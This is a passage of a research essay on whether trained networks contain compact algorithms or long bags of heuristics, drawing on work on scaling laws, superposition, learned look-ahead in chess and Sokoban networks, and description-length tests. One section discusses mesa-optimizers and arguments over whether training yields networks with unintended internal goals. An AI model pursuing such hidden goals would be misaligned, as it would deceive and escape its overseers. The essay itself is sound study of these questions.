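The theory also does not explain where γ and β come from. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the links between distant tokens reflect the hierarchical structure of language, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. They also describe a 2025 model by Łukasz Dębowski that starts from rare words. In it, Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, under which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's hypothesis, that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of context length, and then to a power law for loss. Cagnetta and colleagues call the model highly stylised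 and think it is unclear how well it captures links between distant words. If both ideas are possible, a short grammar or a long vocabulary could produce similar loss curves.

### Power laws without a long tail

Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in data that have no long tail. They generated a random graph of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, then produced sequences by random walk, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. Most points have about 13 neighbours, and in the long run the walk uses every link equally often.

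Small transformers learned to predict the next point. Their excess loss fell as a power law in both the number of parameters (exponent about 1.03) and the amount of data (exponent about 0.75). Exponential curves fit the results much worse.

The target in this experiment is a long list. If the links are truly random, describing them takes about 570,000 bits. But the items are all equally common, so the power law can't come from a tail of rare ones.

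Loss can follow a power law in the amount of training data, D, simply because the learner is estimating probabilities. If someone estimates them by counting how often each point follows another, the excess loss falls roughly as 1/D, because larger samples have smaller random errors. Bahri and colleagues found the same 1/D law in many kinds of network, regardless of the data, when the training examples far outnumbered the parameters.

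Barkeshli and colleagues then used increasingly realistic text. When each token depended only on the one before it, the exponent for parameters was about 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer one. For real text, it was about 0.35 with the standard way of scaling a network's parameters and about 0.5 with a newer one, although the two setups also differed in other ways. A measured exponent may therefore depend on how researchers train the network as well as on the target.

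Another possible cause is the way networks store information. A layer of width m holds m numbers for each token, which is enough to give m features separate directions. It can represent more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, but the features then interfere with each other.

Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) trained small networks to compress a long list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the features. They used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the networks stored the most common features and ignored the rest, so the loss depended on how common the ignored features were, much as in the quanta model.

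With strong overlap, the networks stored every feature, and most of the loss came from interference. When many directions share m dimensions, the square of their overlap is typically about 1/m, so the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m. This held whether the features' frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. The frequencies affected the exponent only when they fell as a steep power law.

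Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the fitted exponent for width as 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width. Loss inversely proportional to width then means an exponent of about 0.33 for parameters, close to the 0.35 from the Chinchilla data. But the review notes that the evidence for superposition concerns the final step, which turns a model's internal state into scores for tokens, and doesn't show that the same mechanism determines the loss in the rest of the network.

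### Telling the explanations apart

A power law alone therefore doesn't show that a target has a long tail of separate skills, or even that it has a long description. The function x² has a short description, yet the error from approximating it with straight segments follows a perfect power law. If loss keeps falling as networks grow, we can infer only that the smaller networks had not found a complete solution, and a compact one might still exist.

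More specifically, the quanta model predicts that networks should acquire single abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), Naidu, Wang and colleagues looked for such sudden gains in ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a graph. For six of them, the loss improved slowly or not at all over a wide range of training compute and then fell steeply.

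Before these drops, while the loss was still almost flat, linear probes already detected useful intermediate results in the networks, such as the carries in addition. Removing the carry from networks that added 16-bit numbers raised the loss from less than a billionth to about 0.03, while a random change of the same kind made almost no difference. A sudden improvement can therefore be the end of a gradual process, which makes it harder to treat a skill as something a network either has or lacks.

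Language models usually improve more gradually. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of Pythia models on individual tokens. Some tokens became easy to predict at a particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. The quanta model can explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta, but a smooth process would produce the same pattern. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They had only one training run for each size, so some of the sudden improvements could be noise.

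Comparing the exponents for parameters and data is another way to test the quanta and manifold models. If the exponent for parameters is 0.35, the quanta model predicts 0.26 for data and the manifold model predicts 0.35. Refitting Chinchilla's results gave 0.37 for data, which favours the manifold model. But Barkeshli and colleagues' own two-layer transformers had exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data, which fit neither model. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from older studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the quanta model.

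Experiments with repeated data are more favourable to the quanta model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, repeating the text several times. The Chinchilla formula predicts that additional text helps small and large models equally, but it helped large models more. A formula based on quanta allows for this, because either too few parameters or too few examples can limit which skills a model learns. Its typical error was 0.013, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula. Adding a number that controls how the two limits combine reduced the error to 0.008.

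These results come from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens of unique text. They suggest that parameters and data jointly limit learning, but a network that approximates a smooth function could also need enough of both. A good fit is therefore only weak evidence for separate skills.

Changing the training data would be a more direct test. If researchers made common features rarer and rare ones more common, the exponent should change under the quanta model but hardly at all under strong superposition, unless the frequencies became very uneven. If they made a single skill rarer, the quanta model predicts that the network would learn it later, or not at all, while its other skills stayed much the same.

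Kandpal and colleagues found that a model got worse at quiz questions when they removed the relevant documents from its training data. This is better evidence than the shape of a loss curve that models learn facts one by one. The same method could test whether models learn grammar this way too. If a model still handled a construction after researchers had removed every example of it from the training text, it must have worked it out from other patterns.

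## Planning and the pursuit of goals

A mind that stored all these facts and skills would still need a way to use them to reach its goals. This planning procedure could be short even if the knowledge it draws on is long, because the same procedure could serve every goal. Someone planning a journey needs to know about trains, and someone planning a dinner party needs to know about the guests, but both might plan in the same way.

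### A search loop in seven lines

This Python program looks for the best situation it can reach within a given number of actions:

```
def plan(state, depth):
    best = (value(state), [])
    if depth > 0:
        for action in actions(state):
            score, rest = plan(effect(state, action), depth - 1)
            best = max(best, (score, [action] + rest))
    return best
```

The program scores the current situation, predicts the result of each possible action and repeats the process from each predicted situation. It returns the highest score it found and the actions that lead to that score. The program is under 250 characters, or 2,000 bits, and nothing in it is specific to journeys or dinner parties.

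The three functions that the program calls supply its knowledge. `actions` lists the options to consider, `effect` predicts what each would lead to, and `value` scores the outcome. For a train journey, `effect` needs a timetable, which is far longer than the program, and `value` has to weigh an earlier arrival against a cheaper ticket.

Knowledge can also save time. With 30 options at every step, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of ten actions. If `actions` keeps only the three most promising options at each step, 59,049 sequences remain. Chess masters seem to use their stored patterns partly to narrow their options like this. A planner with unlimited time could consider every sequence, but it would still need to predict effects and score outcomes.

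### The General Problem Solver

Early AI researchers hoped to solve problems mostly with a general procedure. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) described the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they developed with Cliff Shaw. GPS compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an operation that reduces it. If it can't yet apply that operation, it sets a subgoal of making the operation applicable.

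The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a run in which GPS must derive the formula "(Q or P) and R". GPS drops one subgoal because it is no easier than an earlier one. It then reaches "(P or Q) and R", detects that the left-hand part differs from the goal's, and applies a rule that swaps the two sides of "or". The result is identical to the goal, so GPS stops.

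By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had adapted GPS to eleven kinds of small problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. GPS showed that a short planning procedure can be general, but people still had to supply the knowledge for each kind of problem: the possible operations, the differences that mattered and which operations reduced which differences.

Edward Feigenbaum and others then put most of their effort into giving programs knowledge. In the 1970s a team at Stanford built MYCIN, which recommended treatments for bacterial infections using several hundred rules obtained from doctors. A simple procedure linked the rules. The team removed the medical rules and called the remaining program EMYCIN (for "empty MYCIN"). Researchers then gave it rules for diagnosing lung disease. The same reasoning procedure worked with both sets of rules but was useless without any.

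In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, proposed the general principle that a program's competence comes mainly from its specific knowledge. But chess programs of the same period improved largely by searching faster. The principle seems to fit medicine better than chess, perhaps because a computer can predict the effect of a chess move exactly but the effect of a drug only roughly.

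### Content or architecture

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson thought intelligence consists mostly of content, meaning many facts and special methods that accumulate gradually. He concluded from Lenat's work that architecture is overrated and that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky thought a few features of a mind's design matter far more. His main example was that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, yet only humans have travelled to the moon.

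They cared about this because it affects how suddenly AI might improve. A single team could pull far ahead by discovering a better architecture, but it could not quickly gather a civilisation's worth of content by itself.

A learner's design can be shorter than what it learns. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and has to describe the whole body. The brain's inborn design is therefore at most that long, not counting any information supplied by the cell that reads the genome. What an adult has learned isn't subject to that limit. So Hanson could be right that most of an adult mind is content, and Yudkowsky could also be right that a fairly short design acquired it.

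Their later exchange about AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, shows the same ambiguity. In 2017, starting from only the rules, it learned in a few days to play Go better than any human. The training program was short, but the network it produced had millions of parameters. Yudkowsky saw its success as evidence for the power of simple architectures. Hanson replied that people have long had simple, general tools that outperform humans at particular tasks, and that Go is only one task.

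### Would training favour a search?

GPS searched because its programmers wrote a search procedure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that searches without being programmed to. They call a network a mesa-optimizer if it searches for outputs that score highly on a goal represented explicitly inside it.

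A search can be seen as a compressed policy, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Suppose a network has to solve one long maze. A route with 10,000 left-or-right turns takes 10,000 bits to store, while a program that can solve any maze takes perhaps 2,000. A training process that favors short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even if the network is trained on only one maze.

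Diverse tasks should have a similar effect. In their simple model, training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the range of policies still under consideration. There are N kinds of situation, each requiring a different policy. If it takes f(x) bits of training to build a search worth x bits, then the total for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, but the search can concentrate on the current one. For example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best search then raises the total from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5 when N is 10, from 100 to 125 when N is 100, and from 50 to 100 when N is 200.

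The model assumes that a heuristic learned in one situation is no help in another, which favours search. Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce a search algorithm. A network with little time to answer may do better with heuristics prepared during training. Training also improves a network in small steps, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. The networks that never learned a short cubic rule for numbers modulo 97 show that training can miss a short solution.

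Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes goals differently. When an action leads to a reward, the brain strengthens whatever computations produced it in that situation. A baby who grabs a cup and tastes juice becomes more likely to grab such cups, and later learns to crawl towards juice and ask for it. Pope and Turner call a collection of impulses like these a shard. An adult has many shards, each active in some contexts, and together they influence which plan the adult chooses.

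A study of a maze-solving network by Ulisse Mini, Turner and others fits shard theory. The network learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. If shard theory is right, `value` is a long list of context-bound preferences. The rest of the search loop could still be short, so the theory conflicts more with a compact goal than with a compact search.

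In 2024 Nora Belrose and Pope criticised a common counting argument, according to which a trained network probably has an unintended goal because far more unintended goals than intended ones would lead to good behaviour in training. They pointed out that, by similar reasoning, networks should fail on new data, because most functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers elsewhere. Networks often generalise well, so we can learn little from counting possibilities without knowing which ones training favours. Evan Hubinger replied that one should count parameter settings instead of functions, since simple functions correspond to many more settings than complex ones.

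They also criticised the argument that training favours networks with simple goals. That argument assumes that a network stores its goal in a separate place, but they think a goal is usually just a convenient description of many learned behaviours. If so, a simpler goal would not make the network's description any shorter. Who is right depends on how networks store what they learn, which argument alone cannot settle.

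### Looking ahead in chess

Some of the best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined its 109-million-parameter network without the search program normally used with it. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The study tested whether the network considers the rook move before choosing the knight move.

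Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square. The researchers changed a detail of each position that affected the best move, ran the network on the altered position and copied the numbers for one square into the original run. Copying the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land typically lowered the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most influential of 61 other squares lowered it only to about 37% on average.

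One attention head often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero cut the probability from 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe could read the player's second move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also examined only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas a search compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and looks up to seven moves ahead (counting both players' moves), though this varies greatly between positions.

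In the online exchange *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a chess player objected that Leela may only recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn that the knight move tends to work when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file, and then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can return to h6 and block the check. Such a network would also need information about h4, so interfering with that square would do the same damage.

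One of the study's authors replied that there is no sharp boundary. A pattern might apply only to a king on h8, or also to its mirror image, or to every rook checkmate, or even to trapped queens. Each step replaces many narrow rules with one general rule, which makes the description shorter. The author guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

As a test, the critic proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but leaving one tactic out of the checkmate examples. A network that looks ahead could still detect checkmates that use this tactic by following its own predicted moves, while one that relies on patterns could not.

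A related test used 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in just over half of them. But in problems where the solution was a forced checkmate, it put White's chance of winning at only about 40% when it found the first move, and 30% when it missed it. A player who had seen the checkmate would be certain of winning. Leela may have guessed the first move in many of these very hard problems, so this doesn't rule out look-ahead in easier ones. The author who defended the study also expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

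Even when Leela looks ahead, it may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles where the middle layers had the right move and the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, and it solved 71.7% of them when the researchers pushed it away from its preference for safe play. Look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on Leela's move, and a learned preference that is sensible in most positions can outweigh it.

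### Plans for boxes and rhymes

Researchers have described a planning mechanism more fully in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error, without being given a planning procedure or a separate model of the game.

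Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read off the network's planned movements and box pushes. The planned routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and changed when they ran into an obstacle. They became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before its first move. Editing the internal plan also changed what the network did. In levels with a short and a long path for the player, edits made it take the long one in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer. For box-pushing routes, the figure was 56–81%.

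In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network has separate grids of numbers for planned moves up, down, left and right. If one of these grids contains a planned push to the right, a small filter extends the plan to the next square. Other filters add turns, and walls produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

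This is close to a compact algorithm, because the network applies the same filters at every square. The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made these filters 1.4 times stronger. A list of memorised routes could not have extended to a larger board in this way. The description is incomplete, since the researchers could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 grids.

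Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It clearly forms and revises plans, but it is less clear that it has an explicit goal. The numbers in the grids behave somewhat like estimates of value, but they leave out the small per-step penalty used in training. The network still tends to choose short routes because they connect first. Sokoban makes compact planning unusually easy, since the effects of every push follow from a few rules.

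A language model needs far more knowledge to plan even a line of verse. In the study that found two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers also gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Before the model wrote the first word of that line, its internal state represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Choosing an ending and then writing towards it is a short procedure, but the procedure also requires knowledge of which English words rhyme and which of those make sense in the poem.

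### Removing memories

If planning and reasoning are separate from stored knowledge, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this with OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion parameters. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. A change that destroys one memorised passage hardly affects other text, so the average loss barely rises. The average loss rises much more if the change damages something that many texts depend on.

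The researchers removed the directions with the lowest average curvature from three of the model's 32 layers and measured how much of each ability was left.

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

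Reasoning therefore seems to depend on different parts of the weights than recitation does. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on questions about who runs a company, but hardly changed on the most common kinds of fact. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

The separation fails most clearly in mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. This error is expected if the model does arithmetic with many narrow heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues concluded. But Merullo and colleagues point out that a precise mechanism could be just as fragile if the model uses it for only a few kinds of text. Their edit is also little evidence about the length of what remains, because they left most of the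 model untouched.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar division in training data. They estimated how strongly each of five million documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. Answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there. If a document, such as code for finding the slope of a line, helped with one mathematical problem, it tended to help with others of the same type.

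The models had evidently learned procedures that work for many different numbers, but Ruis and colleagues found this within each type of problem separately. A model could have learned one procedure for slopes, another for equations and thousands more for other tasks. Its reasoning would then also be a long list, though with far fewer entries than a list of answers.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) suggests that some procedures are useful for more than one kind of task. Training language models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics improved what they learned afterwards in several areas. If each procedure served only one kind of task, practice on data without real-world meaning should not have helped.

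### How small could a reasoning core be?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that developers should aim for a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters or fewer that lacks most factual knowledge and looks things up instead. He later suggested that a billion parameters might be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a storage capacity of two bits per parameter, so a model of that size could hold two billion bits. This is small for a language model but about a million times the length of the search loop.

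The results on rare facts support his proposal. Looking things up helped the models that Kandpal and colleagues tested, and Li's comparison suggests that reasoning is much easier than facts to fit into fewer parameters. But a model can also do well on a reasoning test by knowing common problem types, so some of the reasoning gains may come from better-chosen content.

A core with little knowledge would have trouble using a library, because identifying what to look up, choosing a source and interpreting the answer each take some knowledge of the subject. Looking up every chess position wouldn't replace a good evaluation either, because most positions that arise in a search have never occurred before. A model with a medical encyclopedia would still need a way to pick out the symptoms that matter and choose the next question, and MYCIN needed hundreds of rules to do this for bacterial infections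 alone.

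## Tests of whether a set of heuristics is the shortest description

MYCIN's programmers could count its rules because they wrote them, but nobody wrote the rules in a trained network, so anyone who calls it a bag of heuristics has to decide where one heuristic ends and the next begins. If there is no limit on the number of heuristics, the description fits any network. Even the two-line program for addition modulo 113 is equivalent to 12,769 narrow rules, one for each pair of numbers.

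The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis was put forward in a 2024 forum post, whose author called this the hypothesis's biggest weakness. One objection in the comments was that simple parts don't guarantee an understandable whole, since logic gates are simple but computers built from them are not. A commenter also suggested restrictions that would make the claim testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five heuristics in earlier layers, pass on at most 30 bits and have fewer than five different uses. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before committing to such limits.

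These restrictions would make a network easier to understand, but a network could satisfy them with a hundred heuristics or a hundred million. A claim about length must also state that no much shorter description performs the task as well. Chaitin's theorem rules out proving this, so all the available tests involve searching for a shorter description and recording how much the search reduces the length.

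### Code length from the training run

Prequential coding measures a network's description length without examining its internals. A sender and a receiver start with the same inputs, the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender transmits the correct answers one at a time, using fewer bits for answers to which the network already assigns high probability. After each answer, both train their copies of the network on it. The receiver ends up with every answer and the same trained network as the sender, although the sender never transmitted any parameters.

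To estimate the network's share of the bits, one subtracts what the final network would need for the same answers:

length ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(zᵢ)],

where zᵢ is the i-th answer, Pᵢ is the network just before it sees that answer and P_M is the final network. On a plot of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and the final loss, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it.

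Suppose a learner receives all the sums on the 113-hour clock in random order. It guesses blindly for the first 3,800, about as many as Nanda and colleagues' network trained on, and needs 6.82 bits for each. It then works out the rule and needs 0.01 bits for each remaining sum, so its estimated length is about 25,900 bits. A learner that only memorises needs 6.82 bits for every sum, or about 87,000 bits in total. The method therefore distinguishes the two learners. But a slow learner gets a long code even if what it finally learns is short, and the first estimate is still more than 50 times the length of the Python program.

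With a good learner, the prequential code can be much shorter than a plain list of the labels. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied the method to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A plain list of labels for the 60,000 training images takes about 199,000 bits. The prequential code took 4,100, and the network identified 99.5% of test images correctly. Given the images and the training program, 4,100 bits is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the labels and the network together. But a short training program can build thousands of separate detectors, so this bound does not show that the network contains a compact algorithm.

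The difference between the two terms is less reliable than the total. Finzi and colleagues point out that both terms are only upper bounds, and subtracting one upper bound from another need not give an upper bound. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the difference is, on average, an upper bound on the trained network's description length, but that length is measured in a code that gives short descriptions to the networks that the training method tends to produce.

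Requential coding avoids the subtraction. In Qiu and colleagues' description, a student network generates possible training examples, a teacher network picks which ones the student trains on, and the code records only these choices. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The teacher predicts heads with 75% probability, but the student still predicts 50%. Sending one toss to the student takes a full bit, of which 0.81 bits are randomness that no model could predict. Requential coding needs only about 0.19 bits, the difference between teacher and student, plus a small overhead for each batch of examples.

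In Finzi and colleagues' experiments, the prequential estimates were typically several times larger than the requential ones. The two methods mostly agreed on which datasets had more structure, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the totals.

### Shorter proofs

Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove its accuracy with less calculation. The length of the proof then measures how much of the network their explanation compresses.

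Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers use a simple method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that use this explanation to different degrees.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
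|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every set of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention weights | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The guarantees weaken quickly as proofs get shorter still, even though the network's method is simple. The trained weights contain many small errors with no apparent pattern. Unless we know how these errors combine, a proof must allow for the worst case at each step, and the error it allows for soon becomes far larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A network could therefore use a compact algorithm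 and still have no compact proof.

A successful proof is strong evidence for an explanation, as the dispute over how networks multiply permutations shows. Wu and colleagues used their explanation to build an idealised version of each network. The symmetry of this version let them check every product with a single run, and they then bounded how far the real network could differ from it. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every product. The earlier coset explanation gave no useful guarantee.

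Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by changing parts of their networks and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network that could not be using cosets and got similar results. Ablations and similar experiments can therefore seem to confirm a wrong or incomplete explanation, which is a reason for caution about the many heuristics researchers have identified this way.

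A proof can also replace hundreds of apparent heuristics with one formula. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined networks that use the pizza method on a 59-hour clock. Their main network has 512 neurons, each of which seems to push the answer in its own direction. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons of each frequency together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would be

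∫ r(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c),

where φ runs from −π to π and r replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the score from the trigonometric solution. The formula let them limit the error of the whole layer without trying every pair of numbers.

People wrote all these proofs by hand for tasks with known solutions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in many layers as a combination of features from one learned dictionary. For language models of the size it tested, around 33 million parameters, the errors were too large to guarantee anything about a whole model. We therefore can't yet use compact proofs to tell whether language needs a long list of rules and exceptions.

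### Splitting up the weights

Another approach is to search for a network's parts instead of guessing them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. To minimise the description length of the mechanisms the network uses on each input, they made each component as simple as possible and used as few as possible for any one input. The method found the right components in three toy networks whose mechanisms were already known.

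A decomposition of unlimited size, like an unlimited bag of heuristics, can match a network's outputs without explaining the network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a decomposition with one invented component for every training example. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own example, so each input needs only one component, but the whole is just a lookup table. To exclude such decompositions, they require that switching off any combination of components an input doesn't need leaves the output nearly unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for combinations that break this rule.

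They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 active components, of which the model used 205 on average for each token. The decomposition is still rough. When they kept only the components that the method identified as necessary, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training, and a longer search by the adversary found combinations that changed the output drastically.

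The description is short for any single token but not for the model as a whole. Each component consists of two lists totaling 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 components contain 15 to 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the weights they describe. A formula that generated many of the components could make the description much shorter, but the method doesn't search for one. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

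The number of components a method finds depends partly on the researchers' settings. In a toy network from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), one layer should have split into 50 components, but when the penalty for using components was too high, the method produced about one for each input feature. The researchers could recognise this mistake because they knew the correct answer, which nobody knows for a language model.

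In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss, so an ordinary network's solution can be much longer than necessary even when the network performs well. But sparse models need far more computation to reach the same ability, and the tasks tested were ones that obviously have a short rule.

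*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that single neurons may also be easier to read than researchers thought. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. This would make a model's heuristics easier to list, but the list could still be very long. Shortening it would require a rule that generates many entries at once. One template and ten angles generate the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but there is no reason to expect a similar rule for neurons that each store a country's capital.

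### Training for a short description

The methods so far start from whatever training produced. A group at Tel Aviv University and its collaborators instead made description length part of the training objective. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) uses a simple artificial language whose strings have some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. A network can handle strings of any length by counting up for each *a* and down for each *b*.

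The paper shows that this exact solution is not optimal under ordinary training objectives. In any finite sample, some lengths turn up slightly too often by chance, and a network can lower its loss by adjusting its weights to fit these accidents. Weight decay doesn't solve the problem because it favors small numbers, which are not necessarily simple. For example, 0.4983 is smaller than 0.5 but takes more digits to write, and the digits of a tiny number could encode a whole table of answers. When the objective counts the bits needed to write down the weights, fitting the accidents adds more bits than it saves, so the exact solution becomes the best one.

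Counting bits makes training much harder, because the length of a written number doesn't change smoothly as the number changes. The group's earlier 2022 work therefore used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to small networks and keeps the better ones. The search found tiny networks that the group could prove correct for strings of every length.

If ordinary training does not learn a counter, its failure to find a short grammar of English is weak evidence that none exists. But nobody has made such a search work for anything close to English, so it has not found a short grammar either.

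### Ciphers and longer inputs

Some tests require only a model's answers. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "stay" becomes "tubz" with a shift of one and "fgnl" with a shift of 13. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online because people have long used it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. A model that relies on memorised examples should do best at 13, while one that moves letters a step at a time should do best when the shift is small.

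Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy tried this in 2024 with GPT-4 and other models that wrote out their reasoning, and found both patterns. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of steps increased, but it was unusually high for a shift of 13. The models also did better when the decoded word was a common one. In GPT-4, changing only how common the word was raised accuracy from 26% to 70%. They concluded that the models combine memorisation with a noisy form of reasoning.

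The decoding program is the same length for every shift, so the fall in accuracy reflects the number of steps, not the length of the rule. If each step worked 99% of the time, a model would decode a seven-letter word correctly 93% of the time at a shift of one and 43% at a shift of 12. The forum post's author replied in the discussion that a model could produce this pattern with heuristics, such as "b becomes a", that it can chain together only a limited number of times. But 26 such rules and an instruction to repeat them form a compact algorithm that covers every shift and every word.

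Another test is whether the model works on inputs outside its training range. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help compute an answer of 1,500, whereas the school method of addition still works. The Sokoban network passed this test, after a small adjustment, by solving a 40-by-40 level. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that follows the right procedure with a little noise will also fail on long enough inputs.

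### Results that would favour each view

Because only upper bounds on the length of a task's shortest description are available, a single short program that matched a large network on the task would show that a short algorithm exists, but no number of failed searches could show that none does.

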